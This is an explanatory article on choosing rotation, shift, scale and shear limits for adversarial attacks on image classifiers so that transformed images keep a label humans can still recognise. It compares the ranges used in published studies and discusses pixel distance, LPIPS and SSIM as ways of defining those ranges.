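# Keeping the true label clear to humans when images are rotated, shifted and scaled in adversarial attacks

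## What an adversarial transformation is and why its label must survive

An adversarial transformation is a rotation, shift, scaling or similar change that someone makes to an image to get an image classifier to mislabel it. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Researchers use adversarial transformations mainly to test classifiers. They run an attack that rotates and shifts each test image within agreed limits, and count how many images the classifier still labels correctly.

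An adversarial example is any input that misleads a model. Most early research on adversarial examples altered individual pixel values in ways that rarely occur outside a laboratory. Rotations and shifts are common, however, because people tilt cameras and fail to centre things. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that these two changes could greatly reduce the accuracy of networks of that period. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, choosing a damaging rotation and shift for each image cut one network's accuracy from 99% to 26%.

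That number counts against the network only if people can still read the digits.

### One digit, turned too far

Suppose an attack rotates a handwritten 6 by 25 degrees and moves it three pixels to the left, and a classifier now returns 4. The classifier has made a mistake, because people still see a 6. If the attack rotates the digit by 180 degrees instead, people see a 9, and a classifier that returns 9 agrees with them. But a scorer who uses the original label will still count that answer as an error. Somewhere between these two angles, people start to hesitate, and it is unclear that any answer is right.

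Whether the upside-down 6 counts as an error depends on what the scorer compares the classifier's answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conventions for this comparison in the literature. Here f is the classifier, x is the original image, x′ is the changed image, and c is the function that gives any image's true label.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer differs from the classifier's earlier answer.
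- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true label of the changed image.

The 6 that has become a 9 counts as an error under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions (assuming the classifier read the upright digit correctly), but not under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues recommend error region as the default because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier is wrong about the altered image. All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original image correctly and the change did not affect the true label.

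The error-region convention is hard to apply in practice because people usually don't have labels for the changed images. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this reason for using the corrupted-instance convention instead. Engstrom and colleagues also score against the original label. So the usual way of measuring robustness applies the original image's label to the changed image, which is sound only if a person would have given both the same label.

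In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) include this requirement in their definition of an adversarial change, using human vision as the reference classifier. A change is adversarial only if the model and the human gave the original image the same label, the human's label stays the same after the change, and the model's does not. They show that without the second condition, an accurate classifier can look fragile. If two nearly identical images have different true labels, any classifier that gets both right must switch its answer over a tiny distance. They argue that this is why some earlier work reported an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

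### The labelling oracle

We can state the requirement exactly by using a labelling oracle, 𝒪, to represent the ideal human judge, as in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). For any image, 𝒪 returns the true label, or ⊥ if the image has no label. In a digit task, a smudge has no label, and neither does a digit that has slid almost out of the frame.

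A label can therefore fail to survive in two ways. The oracle may return a different label, as with the 6 that turns into a 9, or it may return ⊥. If it returns ⊥, a classifier that must always name a digit will be wrong whichever digit it names.

No such oracle exists, so researchers approximate it with groups of people. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered digit when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned contest in which judges label pictures of birds and bicycles. The judges can also answer "ambiguous / not obvious", which is a workable substitute for ⊥, and only unanimous verdicts count.

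### The formulas

For a rotation and a shift, Engstrom and colleagues place the point (0, 0) at the centre of the image and move the pixel at position (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′):

$$
u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta_u,
\qquad
v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta_v
$$

Here θ is the angle of rotation, and δ_u and δ_v are the horizontal and vertical shifts in pixels. The transformation rotates the image first and then shifts it. With θ = 30°, a horizontal shift of 3 and no vertical shift, the pixel at (10, 0), measured from the centre, moves to (8.66 + 3, 5) = (11.66, 5). No pixel sits at 11.66, so the program blends the values of neighbouring pixels (bilinear interpolation). The rotation also leaves the corners empty, and the program fills them with black.

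Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, extends this to general affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight but may also stretch and slant the image. Six numbers describe one of them, and together they form the setting t = (δ_u, δ_v, θ, φ, s_u, s_v):

$$
A(t) =
\begin{bmatrix}
s_u\cos\theta & -s_v\sin(\theta+\varphi) & \delta_u \\
s_u\sin\theta & s_v\cos(\theta+\varphi) & \delta_v \\
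0 & 0 & 1
\end{bmatrix},
\qquad
\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = A(t)\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The shifts and the angle θ are defined as before. The scales s_u and s_v stretch the image along its two axes. A scale of 1 leaves a length unchanged, 1.2 increases it by a fifth, and unequal scales make a digit fatter or thinner. The shear φ is an extra angle that turns only the vertical axis, so an upright stroke leans like italic type. The bottom row and the added 1 let a single multiplication carry out the shift as well. When φ = 0 and both scales are 1, the matrix reduces to the rotation-and-shift formula. If the shifts and θ are also 0, the image stays the same.

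The origin of the coordinates affects whether the digit stays readable. If the origin is a corner of the image, a rotation moves the digit sideways as well as turning it. Barbany Mayor therefore keeps the central pixel fixed during rotation, shear and scaling, so that only the shift parameters move the digit.

T(x, t) is the image that results from applying setting t to image x. The parameter range, or attack budget, is the set S of settings that the attack may use. In both of these papers S is a box, meaning that each parameter has its own lower and upper limit, which does not depend on the others. The box includes its corners, where every parameter is at one of its limits. With six parameters there are 2⁶ = 64 corners, and at each one the image is shifted, turned, slanted and rescaled to the limit all at once. A person who has looked at each change separately and found it harmless has not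 seen any of these images.

### How an attack searches the box

The attack looks for the setting that is worst for the classifier:

$$
\max_{t \in S} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x,t)),\, y\big)
$$

The loss 𝓛 grows as the classifier puts less probability on y, the label of the original image. High loss and a wrong answer usually occur together, but not always, so Barbany Mayor ranks any setting that produces a wrong answer above any that does not, and uses the loss to break ties.

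Grid search tries every setting on a regular grid over S and keeps the worst. Engstrom and colleagues used five values for each direction of shift and 31 for the angle, so the classifier runs 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 times per image. That is practical for three parameters, but adding five values each for the shear and the two scales would raise the count to 96,875, so grid search is rare beyond rotations and shifts.

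Worst-of-k takes less computation than grid search. It draws k settings at random from S and keeps the one on which the model does worst; as k grows, the result approaches that of grid search. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, even k = 10 cut the accuracy of the standard MNIST network to 73% and that of a standard network for small colour photographs from 93% to 20%. Neither method needs access to the inside of the network. The usual method for pixel attacks needs that access to follow the gradient of the loss uphill, yet it performed worse here because it gets stuck on the loss's many minor peaks.

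The maximisation does not include a human viewer's judgement. If S contains a setting that turns a 6 into a 9, a classifier that correctly answers 9 there has a very high loss against the stored label 6, so the attack will select that setting. A better classifier makes this more likely. Barbany Mayor also remarks that the damaging settings usually lie near the extremes of S. The attack therefore tends to pick limit cases, images with one or more parameters at the end of their range, whose labels are most open to doubt.

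### The validity condition

The requirement on S is now short to write down:

$$
\text{for every image } x \text{ and every } t \in S: \quad \mathcal{O}(T(x,t)) = \mathcal{O}(x)
$$

A range that meets this condition is perceptually valid. Barbany Mayor explains that even in limit cases, a human should clearly see that the original and transformed images have the same label. The condition covers every image and every setting in the range, so a single 6 that someone could mistake for a 9 violates it, however accurately people label the images on average.

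Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, apply a condition of the same form to the network. They call a network robust on an image x if f(T(x, t)) = f(x) for every t in the permitted set. They can check this by encoding the network and the transformation as linear constraints and passing them to a solver, which in principle finds any violation that exists. This method doesn't work for 𝒪, because nobody can write human judgment as linear constraints, so someone has to look at the images. Checking the 10,000 MNIST test digits at all 775 settings in the grid would mean looking at 7.75 million images.

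### Invisible, similar, or still clear

Writers on this subject use three different requirements for a changed image, often without separating them. The first is that the change be invisible, so that a viewer who has both images cannot tell them apart. The second is that the two images look similar, which is a matter of degree with no natural cut-off. Engstrom and colleagues define adversarial examples by visual similarity and concede that a rigorous definition would be extraordinarily hard, since it would have to capture human perception formally. The third, the validity condition, is that the label still be clear. To test this, one shows a person only the transformed image and asks what it is.

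How closely an altered image resembles the original does not determine whether it keeps its true label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 of its 784 pixels. A digit tilted by 30 degrees looks clearly different from the upright one but is usually no harder to name.

A paper can switch from one standard to another within a paragraph. Barbany Mayor sets limits that give "visually similar" images, then restates this as a clear label, introduced by "put differently". Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask for the same answer on any two images that people find indistinguishable, but their examples are changes in camera angle, lighting and distance, which anyone would notice.

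An adversarially transformed image only needs to have a clear label. The classifier's answer is right or wrong about the image it receives, regardless of any earlier image. A photo taken with a tilted camera, for example, has no earlier image to compare it with.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a case in which a real attacker strictly has to stay unnoticed and found no compelling one. In their example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The viewers know that the picture is cropped or filmed off a screen, and they put up with it as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues grant that being hard to notice can help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection. But an attacker who cannot manage it will often succeed with a visible change.

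If the change doesn't have to be invisible and the image doesn't have to stay similar to the original, attacks can use much wider ranges of rotation, shift and scale. The limits must then come from what people can recognise, which depends on the pictures and the list of labels.

### Three collections of images

Most of the work on parameter ranges uses three datasets.

MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, in grey on a black background, each 28 × 28 pixels. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes how each digit was scaled to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box without changing its proportions, then placed in the 28 × 28 frame with its centre of mass in the middle. This leaves a black margin, so a small shift doesn't push any ink out of the frame. Size and position hardly vary in the training data, but slant does, because the standard version keeps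 each writer's slant. An attack's rotation is therefore added to any slant the digit already has.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the dataset from its sources and found that a rounding error leaves the digits' average centre of mass half a pixel from the true centre. Networks they trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test images. No reader would notice half a pixel, so it is less surprising that a shift of several pixels can make a network misclassify a digit.

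CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and Krizhevsky notes that neither automobile nor truck includes pickup trucks, so the oracle would return ⊥ for even a sharp photograph of a pickup. At this resolution, the details that identify many objects are only a few pixels across, and rotation blurs them further through interpolation.

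The version of ImageNet that robustness studies use is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report about 1.2 million training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, in 1,000 classes that include 120 breeds of dog. The photographs come in many sizes, and Engstrom and colleagues worked with 299 × 299 pixels. Each photograph has one label, although it may show several objects. Paid workers saw a candidate image and a class definition, and voted on whether the image contained such an object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, so an image's label can differ from the oracle's even before the image is transformed.

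Photographs have no empty margin, so a shift or rotation can cut off part of the object. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this explained the errors by placing each photograph on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing could leave the frame. Under grid search, the standard networks' accuracy still fell to about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. Lost content therefore did not cause the errors, at least for shifts of up to a tenth of the image and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

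## Fixed ranges chosen by looking at the transformed images

The simplest way to set a parameter range is to transform some images, look at them, and stop before they become hard to recognise. The researcher then applies the resulting limits to every image in the dataset.

### Why researchers set limits by hand

Choosing ranges by eye requires no volunteers or similarity scores, and a few minutes of looking at transformed images is enough to rule out an angle that is plainly too large. If the attack has few parameters, a person can also check the extremes. The ranges of three parameters form a box with 2³ = 8 corners, so checking every corner for one image from each of ten classes takes 80 pictures. Adding shear and two scales raises this to 64 corners and 640 pictures.

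Hand-set limits are also easy to copy. When Barbany Mayor built on the MNIST experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the original network could not be reproduced because its description relied on an online tutorial that no longer existed. But the range consisted of just two numbers, and Barbany Mayor used the same ones.

An angle is also more informative to a reader than a pixel distance. Researchers studying pixel attacks usually cap the pixel distance between the two images, but a small rotation moves many edges onto pixels that used to be background, so the distance is large even when the image looks much the same. In an MNIST example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a brightened copy of a digit was 17.16 away from the original by the pixel distance they used, and a copy with random noise was 16.02 away. The brightened digit should clearly keep its classification, while the noisy one was doubtful,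 but any cap high enough to allow the brightened copy would also allow the noisy one.

Attack and verification software also needs explicit limits. Grid search uses them to place its points, worst-of-k uses them to draw its samples, and programs that prove a network robust need them too. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking networks, intended for use in runway detection during landing. The tool takes a lowest and a highest angle as input and computes bounds on the value of each pixel between those angles. A range in any other form would first have to be converted into a set of intervals.

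### Thirty degrees and a tenth of the image

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. Their only stated reason was to keep the transformed images visually similar to natural ones.

The limit of roughly a tenth of the image size varies by dataset. On MNIST it is 3 pixels out of 28, or 10.7%, and on CIFAR-10 it is 3 out of 32, or 9.4%. ImageNet has the smallest limit relative to image size, at 24 pixels out of 299, or 8.0%. The 24 may come from 224-pixel images, another common size for ImageNet networks, where it would be 10.7%, but the paper does not explain the number.

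The grid had angles 2 degrees apart. Its five shifts in each direction were 1.5 pixels apart on the two small datasets and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. These are the accuracies of the standard networks, in percent:

| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random setting | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
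| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

These figures describe networks of 2017, and progress since then has been uneven. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a network designed to be insensitive to shifts and tests it against an attacker who chooses the worst of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The paper reports a relative loss of accuracy of 2% for its smaller model and under 1% for its larger one, compared with 25% and 14% for similar models. Rotation is still a problem for some systems. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that vision-language models, which respond to images in words, fail badly when given rotated versions of the same image.

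The 2017 networks probably did not fail on CIFAR-10 mainly because the images had lost their labels. A single random transformation lowered the network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, and most random transformations lie well inside the allowed range. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted which angles fooled the networks and found that they did not form one continuous stretch. A network could fail at one angle, succeed at a larger one and fail again at a still larger one. If rotation were gradually destroying the label, the errors should be concentrated at the largest angles.

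MNIST is less clear-cut because the network still classified 94% of digits correctly at a random setting. The fall to 26% therefore depends on rarer settings, and it matters more whether people can read the digits at those. The same paper provides indirect evidence that they can. Engstrom and colleagues trained a second network on the worst of ten random settings for each training image, drawn from a slightly larger range of 40 degrees and 4 pixels. This network gave the original label at all 775 grid settings for 97.9% of the test digits. Nearly all the digits must therefore keep the information that distinguishes them from other classes, although a network might use details that people don't notice. Training of this kind reached at best 71% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet, so the argument supports the range much less well there.

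### Adding shear and scale

Barbany Mayor kept the limits of 30 degrees for rotation and 3 pixels for shifts, and added a shear of up to 20 degrees in either direction and a scale of 0.6 to 1.4 along each axis. The same limits apply to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The shift limit comes from Engstrom and colleagues. Barbany Mayor chose the others by the rule that the label should be clear to a human "even in limit cases".

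This is a better rule than asking for small changes, but the paper describes the limits only as handcrafted. It does not report who looked at the limit cases, how many there were, or whether any were rejected.

At the upper scale limit of 1.4, the 20-pixel box that holds an MNIST digit grows to the full 28 pixels of the frame, so any shift cuts off part of a digit that fills the box. At the lower limit of 0.6, the box is 12 pixels wide. Scaling one axis by 1.4 and the other by 0.6 makes the box 2.3 times as tall as it is wide, or the reverse. Most people could probably still read digits changed in only one of these ways, but the rule also has to cover combinations. For example, a 30-degree rotation with a 20-degree shear leaves an upright stroke leaning at 50 degrees.

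A CIFAR-10 photograph has no black margin, so enlarging it cuts off part of the picture. At a scale of 1.4, the frame shows 1/1.4 = 71% of the original width and height, or 51% of the picture. That is enough to recognize most objects that fill the frame, but a small bird near the edge could disappear. Barbany Mayor notes that shift and scale limits make more sense when they depend on the image size or the nature of the dataset, but uses the same scale for both datasets.

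Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, took this loss of content into account. They measured how much the values inside a network change when its input changes, again on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and scaled the images by factors from 0.5 to 1.25. They stopped at 1.25 because they found that enlarging an image further tends to remove important parts of the object. At that limit, the frame still shows 64% of the picture.

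Their reason is more useful than a general appeal to similarity because it is about a specific problem, which anyone can check by calculating how much of the picture remains. But it doesn't apply to shrinking, which removes nothing from the frame. A factor of 0.5 still squeezes a 32-pixel photograph into 16 pixels, and Quiroga and colleagues give no reason for stopping there or for choosing shifts of 5, 10 and 15%.

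### Narrowing a range by trial and error

Papers rarely describe the looking itself. An exception is the work of Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*. They needed altered images that could inherit the label of the original, and they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. They began with a deliberately wide range and repeated four steps:

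1. Choose one type of transformation and a subset of the images.
2. Draw random settings from the current range, many times over.
3. Look at the results, and check whether the images have lost their meaning or moved far from the originals.
4. Reduce the range and start again.

They stopped when they had a lowest and a highest acceptable value for each transformation. They then treated every setting between the two as preserving the meaning of the image.

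Unlike most papers, this one gives a recipe that another team could follow. Its weakness is that it checks random draws, which fall mostly in the middle of a range. Only one draw in ten lands in the outermost tenth, while an attack searches the whole range for the worst setting. Also, someone who starts with a wide range and narrows it until nothing looks wrong will end up close to the point where images begin to look wrong, with little margin for the images that nobody checked.

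The third step also mixes similarity to the original image with clarity of the label. Merlo and colleagues do not report the bounds they chose, so readers cannot check the images at those limits.

Merlo and colleagues rotated training images until the network's answer changed from right to wrong, and collected just under 10,000 misclassified pictures. Some classes behaved very differently from others. To explain this, the researchers speculate that a rotated T-shirt might look like a shirt, which is a separate class in Fashion-MNIST. If only the network confuses the two, it has made a mistake, but if the rotated T-shirt also looks like a shirt to people, the rotation did not preserve the meaning and the picture should not have inherited its label.

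### Limits taken from the physical world

Engineers who test vision systems for vehicles can get their limits elsewhere, from the movements that the camera will actually make.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The attack rotates the image to imitate the aircraft rolling from side to side. It has six successive limits, from 2 to 30 degrees, and the paper ties them to flight conditions:

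- Up to 5 degrees corresponds to ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, which the system must withstand.
- From 10 to 15 degrees corresponds to heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres on approach.
- From 20 to 30 degrees corresponds to extreme conditions, such as severe wind shear, or to evasive manoeuvres.

The range ends at 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank more steeply than that in standard operations.

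Theau and Ducoffe counted an estimate as a failure if it was more than 1,000 metres off. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, a roll of around 15 degrees was enough to make the system fail on 90% of images. An attack that followed the gradient did no better than random search, and a method that systematically divided up the range did best. Both results match what Engstrom and colleagues had found for classifiers.

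These limits have an advantage over ones chosen by inspection because a pilot or flight records can confirm or correct them. There are also several limits, so a reader can see whether the system fails in light turbulence or only in an emergency. Rolling a camera about its own axis doesn't move the aircraft, so its true position is known from geometry at every angle and no human needs to judge the image.

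In digit and object classification, the correct answer is what people see, so a physically plausible change can alter it. For example, a half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9 is plausible because paper often lies upside down on a desk. An unlikely change can also leave the label intact, since most people would still recognize a truck hanging upside down. Physical plausibility therefore shows which failures are likely to matter in use, but not whether the label survives.

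Theau and Ducoffe describe 30 degrees as the physical limit for rotation, but in their experiment on distance from the runway they search up to 45 degrees and call those rotations physically plausible too.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) connects its ranges to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. It varies the position and direction of the camera and derives the resulting change in the image. In one example, a camera looking at a traffic sign turns sideways by up to 10 degrees, which changes the perspective in a way that no combination of rotation, shift, scale and shear can reproduce. Two of its authors, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, had left the range open in 2018, advising only that users leave out irrelevant settings, such as one that turns every pixel black.

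### The published ranges side by side

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) give no perceptual argument for the rotation and shift limits in *CC-Cert*, which estimates how likely a random transformation is to change a network's answer. They rotate MNIST digits by up to 50 degrees and shift them by up to 30% of the image width. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limits are 10 degrees and 20%. Their text gives a scaling range of 0.5 to 1.5 for MNIST, but their results table gives 0.7 to 1.3.

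*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures, and enlarges the canvas of rotated images so that no corners are cut off. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses rotations of up to 45 degrees, and simulates shifts by cropping 224-pixel squares from images whose shorter side is 336 pixels.

| Images | Source | Rotation | Shift | Scale and shear | Reason given |
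|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Engstrom and colleagues | ±30° | ±3 px (10.7%) | None | Visual similarity |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom and colleagues | ±30° | ±3 px (9.4%) | None | Visual similarity |
| ImageNet | Engstrom and colleagues | ±30° | ±24 px (8.0%) | None | Visual similarity |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Barbany Mayor | ±30° | ±3 px | Scale 0.6–1.4, shear ±20° | Label clear even in limit cases; shift taken from earlier work |
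| MNIST | Pautov and colleagues | ±50° | Up to 30% (8.4 px) | Scale 0.5–1.5 or 0.7–1.3 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Pautov and colleagues | ±10° | Up to 20% (6.4 px) | Scale 0.7–1.3 | None |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Quiroga and colleagues | 25 angles | 5, 10 and 15% | Scale 0.5–1.25 | Greater enlargement removes parts of the object; none for the other limits |
| Fashion-MNIST | Merlo and colleagues | Bounds not printed | Bounds not printed | Bounds not printed | Repeated visual checks |
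| Image classification | *Alias-Free ViT* | None | ±6 px, with pixels re-entering on the opposite side | None | A grid fixed in advance |
| Questions about pictures | *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* | −30° and 30° | ±16 px, horizontal | Scale 0.9 | A light test; cropping rarely removes what the answer needs |
| Object recognition | *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* | 15°, 30° and 45° either way | 224-px crops | Scale 0.5–0.8 | Crops imitate a shift of the object; none for the angles |
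| Runways | Theau and Ducoffe | ±2° to ±30° | None | None | Turbulence and bank angles |
| Traffic sign | Durand and colleagues | Camera turns sideways by 0–10° | None | None | Conditions of intended use |

Papers often limit rotation to 30 degrees, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that limit than it seems, because 30 is a round number, some papers build directly on others, and the reasons given range from visual similarity to the bank angle of an airliner. Limits chosen independently can differ widely. For the same CIFAR-10 photographs, one paper allows three times as much rotation as another.

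Pautov and colleagues, who used the widest limits, tested a network trained on transformed images with 500 MNIST digits. It classified 98.0% of the digits correctly at every rotation they tried, but only 39.6% at every shift they tried. A shift of 8.4 pixels can push 4.4 pixels of a centred 20-pixel digit out of the frame, more than a fifth of its width. Some of the failures may therefore be digits that nobody could read, and we can't tell how many from the accuracy alone.

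### The missing human data

The main objection to all these ranges is that the five papers that set them for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 report no experiment in which people named the transformed images. Where someone did look at the images, the viewers were presumably the authors, who already knew the right label. People recognize a distorted 4 much more easily after being told that it is a 4. Looking at a sample of images can also show that a range is too wide, but it cannot show that the range is narrow enough for every image.

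Defenders of hand-set ranges can reply that the ranges are deliberately conservative. Engstrom and colleagues say they kept theirs relatively small. People read tilted signs and badly framed photographs every day, so a 30-degree rotation probably doesn't stop them from recognising most objects.

This reply is convincing for the claim that Engstrom and colleagues were making, which was that networks were fragile. The effect was so large that a moderate number of invalid images would not change the conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed the network's answer from right to wrong on about 90 of every 100 test images. Even if 20 of those 100 had lost their label somewhere in the range, the network would still have failed on about 70 that people could recognise.

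The reply is weaker when the differences are small. On MNIST, training with the 30-degree box gave 97.3% accuracy under grid search, and training with the 40-degree box gave 97.9%. That gap is 56 digits out of 10,000, so a few dozen ambiguous digits could close it.

A conservative range also can't show that a network is as robust as a person. If people recognise an object rotated by 60 degrees, a network that passes every test up to 30 degrees may still fail on images that people find easy. A range that is conservative in one paper may not be conservative in another. A limit well within what people can recognise when an attack only rotates and shifts the image may leave no margin when the attack can also shrink and slant it, and the justification for a range of 30 degrees doesn't justify one of 50.

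Researchers can avoid part of the problem by not committing to a single limit. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) plots accuracy for scales from 0.1 to 2.0, a range too wide to preserve the label throughout, and readers can set their own limit where they think the objects become unrecognisable. Theau and Ducoffe's graded roll angles serve a similar purpose. An older method computes the smallest transformation that fools the network, an approach Engstrom and colleagues credit to Fawzi and Frossard (2015). However, these methods postpone the judgement about what people can recognise, and a curve is practical for only one or two parameters at a time. Barbany Mayor ends by proposing to replace handcrafted limits with a score that imitates human vision, which would give each image its own set of permitted transformations.

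## Ranges defined by an image-similarity metric

A box limits each parameter separately. Barbany Mayor's proposed replacement limits the outcome instead: the attack may use any setting that leaves the transformed image close enough to the original. An image-similarity metric, a formula that scores how different two images are, decides what counts as close. If d is the metric and ε the cut-off, the range for an image x is

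$$
S_x = \{\, t : d\big(x,\, T(x,t)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\}
$$

This range depends on the image. Turning a round 0 by 30 degrees moves little ink, so most metrics would permit more rotation for a 0 than for a 1. The cut-off also applies to combinations of changes. If an attack turns, slants and shrinks a digit at once, the changes usually add up towards a single limit, which excludes combinations where every change is near its maximum. The same cut-off could also cover changes that have no angle or length, such as JPEG compression, which is Barbany Mayor's example.

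*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applies this idea to many kinds of attack. It counts an image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and it lies within a bound ε of the original under LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS feeds both images to a neural network and compares the network's internal activations, and the result correlates well with human judgements of similarity. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), the defence built on this bound could generalise well to unforeseen attacks. This is the best argument for defining the range by a metric, since limits on rotation and shift cover only those two kinds of change.

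### Why pixel distances fail

The simplest metrics compare the two images pixel by pixel. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white vertical stroke on a black background, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with white pixels counting as 1 and black pixels as 0. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black ones white. The usual distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is then √40, or about 6.32.

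| Change to the image | Pixels changed | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke shifted by 1 pixel | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |
| Stroke shifted by 10 pixels | 40 | 6.32 | 1, if still in the frame |
| Stroke erased | 20 | 4.47 | None |

By this measure, an empty image is closer to the original than a 1 shifted by one pixel, so any cut-off that admits the shifted digit also admits the empty image. The distance also stops growing once the two strokes no longer overlap, so it doesn't distinguish a small shift from a large one. Counting changed pixels gives the same order. The largest change in any one pixel is 1 in all three rows, so that measure doesn't help either.

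The example is extreme because real strokes are wider, but the problem also occurs with real digits. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the altered digits that people gave a new label differed from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average, fewer than the 40 that the harmless shift changes. Barbany Mayor plotted two pixel distances for an MNIST digit at many small shifts. Both rose steeply, whereas a good metric would have stayed nearly flat and close to zero.

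Researchers have mostly used pixel distances without checking whether they match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such distances in their attacks. Of those 27, a fifth assumed a good match without offering evidence, half followed other papers, and the rest gave no justification.

### Structural similarity and the membership test

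Barbany Mayor suggests the structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004 and takes account of how human vision works. SSIM compares the two images through a small window that slides across both. In each window it computes

$$
\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)\,(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)\,(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)}
$$

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in the two images, σ² and σ′² are the brightness variances, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance, which is high when the same places are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares overall brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

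SSIM is higher when two images are more similar, so the range is the set of transformation settings for which the SSIM between the original and transformed images is at least some cut-off. Testing a setting means transforming the image and checking its SSIM against the cut-off, so nobody has to specify a lowest and highest angle.

Grid search and worst-of-k, as Barbany Mayor uses them, need those numbers, so the proposal uses an evolution strategy instead. This search starts from the setting that changes nothing, which always passes the membership test, and draws a new setting at random nearby. If the new setting fails the test, the search draws again. If it passes and is worse for the classifier, the search moves there and takes wider steps. If it passes but is no worse for the classifier, the search stays where it is and takes narrower steps.

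Barbany Mayor left the SSIM range for future work and used the hand-set box in all the experiments, which already show two difficulties. First, with rotations and shifts on MNIST, ten steps of the search left a standard network's accuracy at 38%, while ten random settings cut it to 27% and grid search cut it to zero. A hundred steps did no better than ten. An attack this weak would make networks look more robust than they are. Second, a more elaborate version that learns which parameters do damage together often got stuck because almost every setting it drew fell outside the range. The two workarounds need a box or a way of moving a setting back inside the range, so a test of whether a setting is in range isn't enough. A simpler option would be to draw settings at random from a very wide box and discard those that fail the test.

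SSIM also gives the thin stroke a lower score when it is shifted by one pixel than when it is erased. In an 8 × 8 window that contains both positions of the stroke, the shift scores about −0.14, because the stroke in each image falls where the other image is dark. Erasing the stroke scores about 0. If the stroke is two pixels wide, half of it still overlaps after the shift and the score is about 0.33, so SSIM correctly ranks the shift above erasure. SSIM therefore improves on pixel distance for thicker strokes, but it still compares the same place in both images, and a shift moves everything to a different place.

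### One cut-off for different changes

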